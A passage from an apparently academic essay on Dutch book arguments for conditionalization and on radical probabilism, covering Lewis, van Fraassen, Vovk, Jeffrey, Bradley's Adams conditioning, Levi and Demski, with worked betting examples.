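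Now suppose that she also has credence 0.4 in dry weather, so that her two credences add up to 1.1. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on rain and a ticket on dry weather for $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so she loses $0.10 whatever the weather, which makes the two bets a Dutch book. The bookmaker only needs to know her credences to set it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, one can construct such a book against any agent whose credences violate the axioms of probability. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that an agent whose credences satisfy the axioms is safe from a Dutch book, at least one made up of a finite number of bets placed at one time.

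Because these bets all take place on one day, they can't establish the link that Hacking found missing between an agent's credences today and her credences tomorrow. A betting argument can establish that link only if the bookmaker trades with her on both days.

### An announced departure from conditionalization

Lewis worked out how to do this. Paul Teller published the result in 1973, with full credit to Lewis, long before Lewis published it himself, as Rescorla notes in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*.

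Let E be the proposition that tomorrow is windy and H the proposition that it rains tomorrow afternoon. An agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, so her credence in both is 0.3. She will find out in the morning whether it is windy. She announces that if it is, she will adopt a credence of 0.4 in H instead of the 0.6 that conditionalization requires. The bookmaker then sells her three bets at prices she considers fair today.

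| What the bet pays | Her price today |
|---|---|
| $1 if it is windy and it rains | $0.30 |
| $0.60 if it is not windy | 0.60 × 0.5 = $0.30 |
| $0.20 if it is windy | 0.20 × 0.5 = $0.10 |

She has paid $0.70. If the morning is still, she collects $0.60 and has lost $0.10. If it is windy, she collects $0.20, and her ticket on wind and rain will now pay $1 if it rains. The bookmaker offers her $0.40 for that ticket, and she accepts because her credence in rain is now 0.4. She has received $0.60 in all, so she has again lost $0.10. She no longer holds any tickets, so the afternoon's weather does not affect her loss.

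The $1 ticket and the $0.60 bet together amount to a bet on rain at a price of $0.60, with a refund if there is no wind. She buys that bet at $0.60 and, if it is windy, sells it at $0.40. The remaining bet only spreads this loss, so that she loses something on a still day too. In general, for a $1 ticket, her sure loss is

$$[P(H \mid E) - Q(H)] \times P(E),$$

where Q(H) is the credence she has announced. Here that is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.1. If she had announced 0.8, the bookmaker would have bought the first two bets from her and still sold her the third. On a windy morning he would then have sold her a ticket on rain for $0.80, and she would again have lost $0.10 whatever happened.

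Brian Skyrms proved a converse in 1987, that nobody can make a book over time against a coherent agent who conditionalizes on whichever member of a partition she learns. So in this setting conditionalization is the only plan that avoids a sure loss.

The partition matters, as it did for accuracy. Suppose you have rolled a fair die, and a friend who can see it will tell you either "four or less" or "three or more", choosing at random if both are true. Your credence that the die shows a three or a four is 1/3. Whichever message you hear, conditionalizing on its content raises that credence to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket that pays $1 on "three or four" from you for about $0.33 before you hear the message and sell it back to you for $0.50 afterwards, so you lose about $0.17. If you instead conditionalize on the fact that your friend gave that message, your credence stays at 1/3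 and you lose nothing.

Gallow concludes from conflicts of this kind that the betting arguments for conditionalization are invalid. As usually stated, the rule depends only on an agent's earlier credences and the evidence she gets, but the bets also depend on what else she might have learned. One could instead conclude, more narrowly, that the arguments support conditionalization only when the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. Either way, a bookmaker can exploit some agents who follow the rule exactly.

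### What the bookmaker has to know

In the wind example, the bookmaker used the agent's announcement twice. He sold her the bet on rain, rather than buying it from her, because he knew her credence would fall below 0.6. He also set the side bet at $0.20 because he knew how far her credence would fall.

Suppose she announces nothing. He guesses that she will move to 0.4 and sells her the same three bets, but on a windy morning she thinks the matter over and moves to 0.8. She has paid $0.70 and collected $0.20, and she won't sell her ticket on rain for less than $0.80. If he buys it at that price, she makes a profit of $0.30. Otherwise, she finishes $0.50 ahead if it rains and $0.50 behind if it doesn't. He has no strategy that guarantees a profit.

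His guess might have been right, and then she would have lost $0.10. But people often lose money by changing their minds without having been irrational. Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, give the example of an investor who buys 500 shares at $20, changes his view of the market overnight and sells them at $18. He has lost $1,000 but done nothing foolish. Buying the shares at $20 would have been foolish if he had been certain he would value them at $18 the next day.

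They also describe a physicist who measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records each result as 0 or 1. His prior treats the order of the results as irrelevant. He finds roughly equal numbers of each, so conditionalization tells him to bet on the next result at close to even odds. Then he notices that his record matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π. He now has credence 0.99 that the next result will match the next digit. Fuchs and Schack hold that he is coherent. He had no plan for this case, so nobody could have used it against him. (Even an announced plan would have cost him almost nothing per dollar staked, because the sure loss is proportional to his earlier credence in the evidence, and on the simplest version of his prior that credence is below 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰.)

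Does it matter who can predict the change? A psychologist might know how the agent will react to the wind although she herself doesn't, and he could then make money from her reliably. Demski, asked about this after a talk, accepted that he could but denied that this would be a proper Dutch book. A bookmaker who knows more than his customer can always profit from her, just as he could if he had seen tomorrow's racing results. A Dutch book is supposed to reveal a fault in her credences, and so it has to work for a bookmaker who knows only what she knows. The premise the argument needs is therefore that the agent herself can predict her response. Fuchs and Schack write it as

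$$P(Q(H) = q \mid E) = 1.$$

The premise of the betting argument is that the agent is certain today that, if E is true, her new credence in H will be q. The requirement that she should not foresee a sure loss then implies that q = P(H | E).

### A man who changes his rule

Van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) applied the argument to someone who gives up conditionalization for another rule. In its example, Bayesian Peter is about to watch someone toss a die of unknown bias. He thinks the chance of an ace is equally likely to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. If the first four tosses are aces, conditionalization will raise his credence in a fifth ace to about 0.87. A travelling preacher then persuades him that hypotheses deserve extra credence when they explain the evidence well. The hypothesis that the die always lands ace would explain four aces very well, so under the preacher's rule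 Peter's credence in a fifth ace will rise to 0.9 instead.

A friend offers Peter three bets. The first pays $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not, the second pays $1,300 if the first four are not all aces, and the third pays $300 if all four are. Given his credences, the bets are worth $325.05, $970.67 and $76.00 respectively, so Peter pays $1,371.72 for all three. If the first four tosses are not all aces, he collects $1,300. If they are, he collects $300 and sells the first bet back for $1,000, because his credence that the fifth toss will not be an ace is now 0.1. He loses $71.72 either way.

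Peter lost money because he adopted the new rule but kept his old credences about the die, not because he changed his mind about explanation. Suppose that on the day of his conversion he had also lowered his credence in four aces followed by something else, so that his credence in a fifth ace given four was already 0.9. He would then have paid only $253.33 for the $10,000 bet. The three bets would have cost him exactly $1,300, and he would have broken even. But the preacher's concern for explanation would then have changed only his prior, and he would still be updating by conditionalizing.

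Peter didn't move from one prior to the other by conditionalization. But his friend could have exploited that change only if Peter had foreseen the preacher's visit and its effect on him.

Van Fraassen says that any rule like the preacher's, "once adopted as a rule, makes us incoherent". He likens rationality to English law, under which everything not expressly forbidden is permitted, rather than Prussian law, under which everything not expressly permitted is forbidden. He credits this contrast to Oliver Wendell Holmes. On his view, an agent who follows a rule must conditionalize, since she would otherwise sabotage herself by her own standards, but she has no obligation to follow a rule. Kvanvig rejects both claims, and argues that the second faces a dilemma because good reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can undermine a conclusion that was reasonable without it.

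### Is all advice predictable?

A defender of conditionalization can reply that anyone who wants guidance cannot avoid the betting argument in the way van Fraassen proposes. Any answer to the question of how you should respond to evidence will be a rule. If you accept the rule, you know how you will respond, and the bookmaker can plan bets around it. Skyrms (1993) gives this reply some support by arguing that coherence over time is a property of an agent's whole strategy for responding to evidence, and that people become sceptical about it when they look only at one credence from today and one from later.

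The reply is correct about much vague advice. Suppose you tell the agent that if it is windy, she should use her judgment to choose a credence in rain between 0.2 and 0.5. She can't predict her exact credence, but she knows it will be below 0.6. The bookmaker sells her the same bets as before, except that the one on wind now pays $0.10 and costs $0.05. She has paid $0.65 in total. On a still day she gets back $0.60. On a windy day she gets back $0.10 plus at most $0.50 for her ticket, so she is sure to lose at least $0.05 whatever the weather.

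An updating plan can also be random. Pettigrew, in *A Note on Deterministic Updating and van Fraassen's symmetry argument for Conditionalization*, repeats his earlier objection that the usual arguments for conditionalization assume without justification that an updating plan must be deterministic. Suppose she plans to toss a coin if the morning is windy, and to move her credence in rain to 0.4 if it lands heads and to 0.8 if it lands tails. The average is 0.6, which equals her present credence in rain given wind, but she can still be exploited if she has credences about the coin and regards it as irrelevant to the weather. Her present credence in rain given wind and heads is then also 0.6, yet she plans to move to 0.4 in that case. The bookmaker can use the original strategy on "windy and heads", to which she gives credence 0.25, and make a certain profit of (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.25 = $0.05.

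Now suppose that she changes her credence by thinking instead of by tossing a coin. On a windy morning she will think about the forecast, and she expects to finish at 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability. She also trusts her thinking, so her present credence in rain, given that it is windy and she ends up at 0.4, is 0.4, and likewise for 0.8. She is certain that she won't move to 0.6, her credence in rain given wind, but the bookmaker can't use this to make a book against her. If he sells her a bet on rain that applies only if she ends up at 0.4, she will pay only $0.40 for it today, and she will sell it for the same price tomorrow.

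The agent can follow the advice "Think it over, and trust the result" even though she can't work out in advance what she will conclude. That is enough to answer the defender's reply as it stands. He may say that she is really conditionalizing on the outcome of her own thinking, but then conditionalization no longer determines in advance what she should conclude from the wind. The reply does show that nobody can sensibly recommend a departure from 0.6 if the agent already knows its direction or regards it as arbitrary.

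### Bets on one's own future credence

An agent without a known updating rule is still not free to change her mind in just any way. If she has credences about her own future credences, the bookmaker can base bets on them, which gives a betting argument for the martingale property.

Suppose an agent's credence in X is 0.7, and she expects it to be either 0.9 or 0.3 next week, with equal probability. Her expected future credence is 0.6, but the martingale property requires it to be 0.7. A bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on X for $0.70. He also pays her $0.60 for a note promising that next week she will pay him a number of dollars equal to her credence in X at that time. She considers this price fair because she thinks she is equally likely to owe $0.90 or $0.30. Next week he buys the ticket back at the price her new credence implies.

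| | If her credence becomes 0.9 | If it becomes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket today | −$0.70 | −$0.70 |
| Sells the note today | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Sells the ticket next week | +$0.90 | +$0.30 |
| Pays what the note requires | −$0.90 | −$0.30 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

What she receives for the ticket next week always cancels what she owes on the note, so only the difference between today's two prices remains, whether or not X is true. The bookmaker doesn't need to know why her credence might change or whether she follows a rule.

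A similar set of bets supports the stronger reflection principle. In Fuchs and Schack's version, an agent's credence in X, conditional on her future credence in X being q, is higher than q. The bookmaker sells her a bet on X. If her future credence turns out to be q, he buys the bet back for q, and otherwise he refunds it. A side bet on her future credence makes her loss certain, as the side bet on the wind did.

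The argument for the martingale property requires more assumptions than the one for the axioms. The agent must have definite credences about her own future credences and be willing to bet on them. Both parties must be able to find out next week what her credence is, to settle the note. She must be sure today that she will trade at her new prices next week. A dollar must be worth as much to her next week as it is now, which Fuchs and Schack make explicit by assuming an interest rate of zero. Bets she accepts separately must also remain acceptable together.

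The most important assumption is that she is willing to bet on her own credences. Without the note, the bookmaker can only sell her the ticket for $0.70 and hope to buy it back for less. If her credence rises to 0.9, she makes $0.20. If it falls to 0.3, she loses $0.40. By her own credences she expects to lose $0.10, which is a good reason not to buy the ticket but isn't a sure loss. Demski describes this strategy as buying low and selling high on any predictable drift in her beliefs, and he uses the same idea against an agent who changes her mind back and forth forever.

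The bets also don't show her how to fix the problem. She could lower her credence in X to 0.6, or decide that her future credence is more likely to be 0.9 than she had thought. Fuchs and Schack likewise treat the reflection principle as a way to detect incoherence, and leave the agent to decide how to remove it.

### How little coherence requires of a sequence

In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) shows that if an agent announces her credences each day but never announces credences about her future credences, almost no requirements of coherence over time remain. In his setup, a forecaster announces each morning a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days from then until a final date, and never gives any sequence probability zero. A bettor can buy and sell tickets at the forecaster's current prices.

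Since the full series of forecasts becomes known only when it is too late to bet, Vovk adapts the Dutch book. He asks whether the bettor has a strategy that makes a profit on the series that actually occurs and could not have lost money on any other. He calls such a profit a gratis gain and proves that none exists. Any series of forecasts, combined with any weather, could have come from a forecaster who was conditionalizing on information beyond the record of wet and dry days. If a forecaster gives Friday's rain a probability of 0.9 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, he may have received new satellite data overnight. As Vovk remarks, a serious forecaster gets such data all the time, so nobody could write down in advance everything he might learn.

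This doesn't contradict Lewis's result, because Vovk's bettor can't know the agent's response before the evidence comes in, as Lewis's bookmaker did, or bet on her future credence, as the bookmaker with the note could.

Vovk proposes a more demanding test. The bettor starts with one unit of money and may never go into debt. If he becomes very rich, that counts as evidence against the forecasts, although he might have lost his unit. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of rain on Friday at 0.5 every Monday and raises it to 0.6 every Tuesday. Tickets that pay one unit if it rains are priced at the forecaster's current probability. A bettor who spends all his money on these tickets each Monday and sells them on Tuesday makes 20% a week. After half a year he has about 114 times what he started with. This was not guaranteed, because the probability might have fallen in any week. But the forecaster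 would find it hard to maintain that nothing was wrong with his method. Such a test can count against an agent's way of updating even when the agent has never stated a rule, though only after the fact and by degrees.

### Does a sure loss show irrationality?

Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, questions whether these losses show any irrationality. He compares an agent at two times with a married couple who share a bank account. Suppose the wife's credence in rain is 0.7 and the husband's is 0.4. A bookmaker charges the wife $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from the husband for $0.40. The tickets cancel out, so the couple are certain to lose $0.30. Christensen finds it absurd to conclude that spouses must have the same credences. The couple's sure loss doesn't show that either spouse is irrational, so it is unclear why a sure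 loss to one person at two times should show that she is.

Fuchs and Schack reply that the couple should aim to agree. Once they discover the potential loss, one can give way, or they can talk it through and compromise. That seems too strong, because although the couple have good reason to coordinate their bets, they could do so by agreeing that only one of them will deal with bookmakers, and still disagree about the weather. An agent who foresees a change in her own credences can similarly protect herself by refusing to sell back next week the bets she buys today.

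Sometimes she would be wrong to remove the mismatch itself. William Talbott imagines someone who ate spaghetti last night and is almost certain of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten and expects to have forgotten this dinner a year from now, so she expects her credence then to be 0.1. If her credence today is 0.99, the ticket and the note would cost her $0.89. Yet it would be silly for her to doubt today what she had for dinner because she is going to forget it. Cases where someone expects a drug to distort her judgment have the same structure.

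Christensen's comparison is less convincing for a person who has announced that she will not conditionalize. Her credence in rain given wind might be 0.6, while she plans to adopt credence 0.4 in rain if she learns that it is windy. She holds the credence and the plan at the same time, no second person is involved, and she doesn't expect to forget anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a real tension here, but notes that it looks less like inconsistency than a violation of the probability axioms does. She can remove the tension by changing either the plan or the conditional credence, and the bets give her no reason to prefer one change to the other.

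## Radical probabilism: changing one's mind without a fixed rule

The betting arguments work against an agent who can predict how she will respond to evidence. Jeffrey thought that people often can't predict this and aren't irrational for it. He begins by asking whether an agent's evidence usually gives her anything to conditionalize on.

### No certain evidence

To conditionalize, an agent needs a proposition that her experience has made her certain of. Jeffrey remarks that the senses are not telegraph lines that carry such sentences from the outside world. An experience may make her certain of many propositions at once, and her new credences will depend on which one she conditionalizes on. Jeffrey says that even the conjunction of them all usually leaves out too much. In Rescorla's example, the agent who saw the vase in poor light was certain only that it was blue or green, and that proposition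 left out how the vase looked, which favoured green.

Ramsey had raised a related objection to the theory of John Maynard Keynes, who treated probability as a logical relation between a proposition and what one knows for certain. Ramsey pointed out that a person may think she remembers something without being sure of it. Her uncertain memory seems to give her some ground for believing it, but Keynes's theory did not allow for such a ground.

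In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski presents the dispute as an imaginary conversation between Jeffrey and a dogmatic probabilist. Someone sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. The dogmatist says that she must have done so because of some evidence of which she is fully certain, and Jeffrey asks him to name it. The dogmatist first suggests the experience of looking at the cloth, but she isn't certain that it was cloth. He then suggests the fact that she had some experience or other. She may well be certain of that, but it doesn't explain why she is 80% confident of red. Next he suggests what happened in her eye, but she doesn't know in detail which photons reached her retina or how her rods and cones responded. The retina also processes their responses before it sends anything to the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and the visual cortex processes the signal again.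 The dogmatist never finds anything that she is certain of and that would also explain the 80%.

This argument is persuasive about people but less so about every possible agent, because a machine could treat the numbers it receives from a camera as certain while doubting that the camera is accurate. Demski's dogmatist objects that Jeffrey is describing human frailty, not ideal rationality. Jeffrey answers that the uncertainty could come from anywhere, and that he has only dropped an assumption nobody had justified. That is a good answer to someone who claims that all rational agents have certain evidence, but it gives someone designing an agent no reason to want one that lacks certain evidence.

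### Permitted, not required

In the cloth example, Jeffrey's rule has the agent move her credence in red to 0.8, keep her credences conditional on red and on not-red, and calculate her other credences from these. Jeffrey did not propose this as the new law of learning, though several results seemed to support such a law. They show that, on various measures of the distance between two sets of credences, the rule changes the agent's old credences as little as possible while giving the members of the partition their new values. That sounds like a justification, since it seems sensible to change one's mind no more than experience requires.

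Jeffrey accepted the results but denied that they justify the rule. If the agent's conditional credences stay fixed, the formula follows from the axioms, and she doesn't need a measure of distance to support it. If they don't stay fixed, the formula gives the wrong answer, however close that answer is to her old credences. He thought the results show that the measures of distance are good ones, and that these measures might suggest principles for cases where no useful partition is available.

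Conditional credences can shift for bad reasons. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley mentions someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. The shock may alter her other beliefs in ways unrelated to the information. Defenders of conditionalization can set such cases aside, because the rule is meant to describe only the rational effects of learning. But they still need to rule out reasonable changes that violate rigidity.

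Demski's fluid updates, like the response to a surprising proof, are meant to be reasonable changes of this kind. He contrasts them with planned responses, such as deciding in advance to believe that one is hallucinating if one sees a UFO land in the yard and little green men climb out.

Breaking rigidity is different from being unpredictable, although Demski treats them as the same thing. An agent might be unable to predict her response and then happen to keep all her conditional credences, which preserves rigidity. If she could predict that she would break rigidity, a bookmaker could exploit her. The betting argument therefore shows only that a coherent agent who breaks rigidity couldn't have predicted it.

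(Demski's own interest in fluid updates comes from cases where an agent reaches better conclusions by thinking for longer. He finds it remarkable that Jeffrey arrived at the same view without that motive.)

### Changes in conditional credence

Bradley proposed a formula for cases where rigidity fails, then argued that it has limits too. He had heard that a magpie disturbed with young in its nest may dive-bomb the intruder. This raised his credence that a magpie would attack someone who approached it, conditional on its having young. It gave him no reason to change his credence that magpies have young, which he based on statistics.

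Let A be the proposition that the bird has young, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be a partition, here "it attacks" and "it doesn't". Suppose that the agent's credence in each Bᵢ given A changes from P(Bᵢ | A) to Q(Bᵢ | A). Bradley's rule, which he calls Adams conditioning after Ernest Adams's theory of conditionals, sets her new credence in any X to

$$Q(X) = \sum_i P(A \text{ and } B_i \text{ and } X)\,\frac{Q(B_i \mid A)}{P(B_i \mid A)} + P(\text{not-}A \text{ and } X).$$

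The rule rescales the probabilities of the possibilities in which A is true and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose A is the claim that a bird has young, and an agent's credence in A is 0.4. She thinks the bird is 25% likely to attack if it has young and 5% likely if it doesn't. A warning then raises the 25% to 75%.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young, and attacks | 0.10 | 0.30 |
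| Young, and doesn't attack | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| No young, and attacks | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| No young, and doesn't attack | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Her credence in an attack rises from 0.13 to 0.33, and her credence that the bird has young stays at 0.4. Bradley calls this rule, Adams conditioning, the exact complement of Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's rule changes the agent's credences in the members of a partition and keeps her credences conditional on them fixed, whereas Adams conditioning changes her credences given A and keeps her credence in A fixed. Adams conditioning is correct when her credences do change in this way and her credences conditional on "A and Bᵢ" and on not-A also stay the same.

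Conditionalizing on what the informant said can lower her credence in something he told her nothing about. Suppose he had told her that a magpie with young always attacks. If she conditionalizes on the proposition that either this bird has no young or it will attack, she removes the second row of the table, and her credence that the bird has young falls from 0.4 to 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. But she has learned only how magpies behave, not whether this one has young. McNamara (2024) objects to conditionalization on the same grounds, that it looks wrong for credence in the "if" part of a conditional to drop whenever one learns the conditional.

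Adams conditioning isn't right for every conditional either. McNamara cites a case from Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn in which Harry is puzzled to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her on a skiing holiday. Harry should now be more confident that she passed, because that would explain the outfit. But Adams conditioning on the new conditional credence would leave his confidence that she passed unchanged.

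A defender of conditionalization has a better option than the one with the magpie's second row, which is to have the agent conditionalize on the fact that her informant made the remark. If she considers the remark equally likely whether or not this bird has young, her credence that it has young won't change. This works if she already had credences about what the informant might say and how that would bear on magpies. Bradley says he had no such credences himself. Facts about the birds' biology no doubt support what he came to believe, but he was largely ignorant of them. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), he argues that a change in a conditional credence can be basic, meaning that it can't be analysed as the result of conditioning on some fact.

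*A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley 2012) matches three updating rules to three kinds of input within a single framework. Conditionalization applies when the agent learns that an event occurred, Jeffrey's rule when it learns new probabilities of events, and Adams conditioning when it learns new conditional probabilities. But the agent still has to judge which kind of input an experience provided, and some experiences don't fit any of the three.

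Bradley gives the example of a woman who may take the bus or walk to an appointment. Her credence that she will take the bus is 0.6. Her credence that she will be late is 0.2 given that she takes the bus and 0.1 given that she walks, which makes it 0.16 overall. She then hears about roadworks, and her credence in being late given that she takes the bus rises to 0.7. Adams conditioning keeps her credence in taking the bus at 0.6 and raises her credence in being late to 0.46. But she doesn't want to be late, so learning about the roadworks makes her less likely to take the bus. If her credence that she will take it falls to 0.1, her credence in being late is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.16 again.

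Jeffrey's rule fails here because a conditional credence has changed, and Adams conditioning fails because the credence in its condition has changed too. Applying Adams conditioning first and Jeffrey's rule second reproduces the result. But the second step requires the figure 0.1, which neither rule supplies, so she has to judge how much the roadworks should deter her.

Evidence about A can also change your credence in what would follow from A. If you gather that someone is going to take the bus, you might infer that he knows it is reliable, and so lower your credence that he will be late if he takes it. Both forms of conditioning assume that evidence about A has no bearing on what would follow from A, and that evidence about what would follow from A has no bearing on A. Bradley doubts that this holds in general. He concludes that the forms of conditioning are tools in what Jeffrey called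 "the art of judgement", not rules of inductive logic.

The example shows that none of these rules, applied to these propositions, fits everything a sensible person does. It leaves open whether a richer set of propositions would let her conditionalize. She could have had credences about roadworks and about how she would react to them, but she may have had none before she heard the news.

### Levi's revisable commitments

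Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he distinguishes an inquirer's full beliefs, which she treats as settled for the purposes of inquiry, from her confirmational commitment, a function that assigns a state of credence to each body of full beliefs she might come to have. If K is her present body of full beliefs and C is her commitment, her present credences are C(K). If she added E to her full beliefs and changed nothing else, her credences would become C(K + E).

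Levi requires C(K + E) to be what the agent would get by conditionalizing C(K) on E. Unlike the ordinary updating rule, this constrains a single function, C, that she holds at a single time. So she will conditionalize tomorrow only if she still has the same C then. Levi called keeping C "confirmational tenacity", and he denied that rationality requires it. Hacking had noticed that the Bayesian argument needs a premise connecting today's credences to tomorrow's, and for Levi that premise is that the agent doesn't change C overnight.

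After drawing ninety red balls in a hundred, the woman who used Carnap's method with λ = 1000 had a credence of 0.54 that the next ball would be red, while her friend with λ = 2 had 0.89. Each method is a function from samples to credences, and each user conditionalizes faithfully. If she adopts her friend's method, her credence jumps to 0.89 although she has drawn no further balls. On Levi's account, her full beliefs are unchanged and she has revised her commitment. Levi can therefore say that λ = 1000 was her rule and that she changed it, whereas Field's defender had to say that it was never her basic rule.

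Levi thought that an inquirer needs a justification for changing her views, but not for the views she already holds. Two people whose commitments conflict may have a good reason to suspend judgment between those commitments, so that neither takes for granted what the other disputes. Levi allowed for this by representing a state of credence as a set of probability functions. If the woman suspends judgment between λ = 1000 and λ = 2, her credence in red becomes a range from 0.54 to 0.89 instead of a single number.

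Suspending judgment doesn't settle which method to use, though. Suppose the next hundred draws also include ninety red balls. Conditionalizing every function in the set moves the ends of the range to about 0.57 and 0.90, which hardly narrows it. To drop λ = 1000, she has to judge that its record is bad enough, and the set doesn't determine whether it is.

Jeffrey also represented belief by sets of probability functions, and noted that Levi had adopted what looked like the same idea but called it un-Bayesian. Levi's inquirer gives her full beliefs credence 1, although she may later give them up, whereas Jeffrey thought that an agent need not be certain of anything she learns. He wrote that it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots". Simon Huttegger uses this line as the epigraph to a chapter titled *Radical Probabilism*.

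They also differed over what a change of mind consists of. Levi divides it into a change in full beliefs and a change in commitment, so one can ask of any shift how much was learning and how much was a new way of learning. Jeffrey compares only the old credences with the new ones. If rigidity fails, he doesn't go on to ask whether she has adopted a new rule, because he never supposed that she had one. Levi therefore gives the more direct answer to whether a Bayesian can change her updating rule. She must have a rule at any given time, and may have a different one later. (If she foresees the revision exactly, Lewis's bookmaker can still exploit her, just as van Fraassen's could exploit Peter.)

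### Demski's "meta-Bayesian update"

In the section "Making the Meta-Bayesian Update" of *Radical Probabilism*, Demski applies the view to changes in a person's whole way of thinking. He starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Pascal's Muggle", which considers someone who gives a hypothesis a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to 1. Conditionalization leaves her with a credence of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so she still dismisses it. Yudkowsky says she should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether her prior was a mistake, because people with well-calibrated priors shouldn't meet misleading evidence that strong until they are ten billion days old. In a milder case, the prior is one in a quadrillion and the evidence favours the hypothesis by a billion to one. Conditionalization gives about one in a million, but Yudkowsky would say that his prior had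 been wrong.

Demski claims that radical probabilism lets a person substantially change how she thinks without our having to treat the change as something as extreme as self-modification. He also claims that becoming a radical probabilist is itself a change of this kind. He gives some everyday examples to show that people already make such changes.

An agent may change her probabilities to correct for overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose that events she considers 80% likely happen 90% of the time. She ought to notice this and raise her probabilities, even if she can't explain the pattern. Until she does, a bookmaker can offer her $0.85 for a ticket that pays him $1 if such an event happens. She accepts because she values the ticket at $0.80, and he makes about $0.05 a ticket in the long run. Demski admits that this isn't a standard Dutch book, since the bookmaker takes a risk. He also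 mentions someone who distrusts her own argument because similar arguments of hers have often been wrong, and he thinks that this kind of reflection fits poorly with Bayesian updating.

Another case is doubting a hypothesis without having a better one. A run of surprises may make her suspect that her theory is wrong, although it still predicts events better than anything else she can think of. Suppose her credence in it falls from 0.95 to 0.6, and the rest goes to "something I haven't thought of". To reach 0.6 by conditionalizing, she would need "something I haven't thought of" to have made the surprises about thirteen times as likely as her theory did, but it made no predictions. According to Demski, she moved her credence using habits of doubt that had served her well in the past.

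A conditionalizer can handle these examples if she had the right doubts beforehand. In the quadrillion case, suppose she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that her estimate was mistaken, and that the hypothesis would have a probability of one in a hundred if so. Evidence favoring the hypothesis by a billion to one would then raise her credence to about 0.91 by conditionalization alone. But her prior would have been about one in a hundred million, not one in a quadrillion, with almost all of it coming from the possibility of a mistake. Demski himself has made the same point, asking whether a prior that one would abandon so readily should have been that low to begin with.

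Calibration works similarly. If 80% was only her first impression, she can conditionalize on having had that impression, as the doctor did with her diagnoses. If 80% was her considered credence, which already took her record into account, raising it to 90% without learning anything more is a fluid update. Demski says that calibration corrections are not well modelled as Bayesian updates, which is right in the second case, though people rarely know which case they are in.

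His first claim also depends on what counts as changing a way of thinking. A fluid update alters conditional credences, which largely determine how someone will respond to the next piece of evidence. An agent who stops trusting her first impressions will react differently to the next one without anyone altering her brain. But the brain process that produced this change may be the same one that produced all her earlier changes. Demski's dogmatist makes this point when he insists that some mechanism must generate her updates, and Jeffrey replies only that she may not know what it is. So she can revise the method she would describe as hers while the underlying process stays the same. This avoids self-modification, but partly because radical probabilism has already given up the fixed rule she would have had to modify.

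### Guidance, and what is left of Bayesianism

The dogmatist's main complaint is that epistemology ought to tell people how to form rational beliefs, and that "however we want" isn't an answer. Demski's reply is that advice can be useful without being a formula. He stresses that radical probabilism is not a licence to update at will, and that most people can keep most of their Bayesian habits. His most definite advice is that an agent who is going to find out whether E is true should not expect to depart from her conditional credences on average. Her present expectation of her later credence in X, given E, should equal her present credence in X given E:

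$$\mathbb{E}[\,Q(X) \mid E\,] = P(X \mid E).$$

He offers no proof and warns that the principle may need further conditions. The agent who planned to think about the forecast on a windy morning satisfies the principle, because the two results the agent considered equally likely, 0.4 and 0.8, average 0.6.

This advice is about what to expect of one's thinking, and it doesn't help her choose between 0.4 and 0.8 once the wind has come. A dogmatist gets a definite number, 0.6, from his prior, but Demski points out that Bayesians have had great trouble explaining where priors should come from. Dogmatists also take their observations as given. Radical probabilists take a wider range of influences as given, so each side relies on something it doesn't explain. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that radical probabilism is uniquely empty, though only dogmatism gives a definite number to someone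 who wants guidance.

A reader of Demski's raised a harder objection, that little is left of Bayesianism without conditionalization. The only remaining requirement is that the agent not be open to a Dutch book, and a Dutch book is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does. That seems to depend on what the agent could have known, and explaining this is most of what one wanted from a theory of knowledge. If the requirement refers instead to what she actually believed, it is easy to state, but whoever designs her must get her to believe sensible things. The reader also asked how a view that merely generalizes ordinary Bayesianism could guarantee that beliefs settle down or become well calibrated, when ordinary Bayesianism doesn't.

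Demski conceded the last point and said that radical probabilism is only "mostly" a generalization. To the rest, he answered that there are several versions of the view:

- Jeffrey's own version may indeed leave very little, since Jeffrey didn't think agents must be able to state their probabilities. Demski said he was unsure of the details.
- A simplified version keeps the probability axioms and gives up only the requirement to conditionalize. It takes for granted what the agent could have known.
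- In Skyrms's work on deliberation, a change needn't be a conditionalization so long as the agent is moving towards something better.
- Logical induction, a procedure for assigning credences to mathematical claims, includes an account of which bettors the agent has to withstand.

Demski also mentioned a version by Glenn Shafer and Vovk, which he did not know well. The reader replied that the simplified version then assumes something no easier to achieve than its result, and Demski said that he valued radical probabilism largely as a way into logical induction. His defence therefore supports the fourth version much better than the second.

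The simplified version is still enough to settle the narrower question of whether a change in credences is permissible. On this view, a change is permissible if the agent's credences are coherent before and after it and she could not have foreseen a loss from it. Judging this requires the axioms and her own expectations, but not a full theory of what she could have known. However, many permissible changes are foolish, and the simplified version doesn't distinguish them from wise ones.

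### The convert and the hard-wired agent

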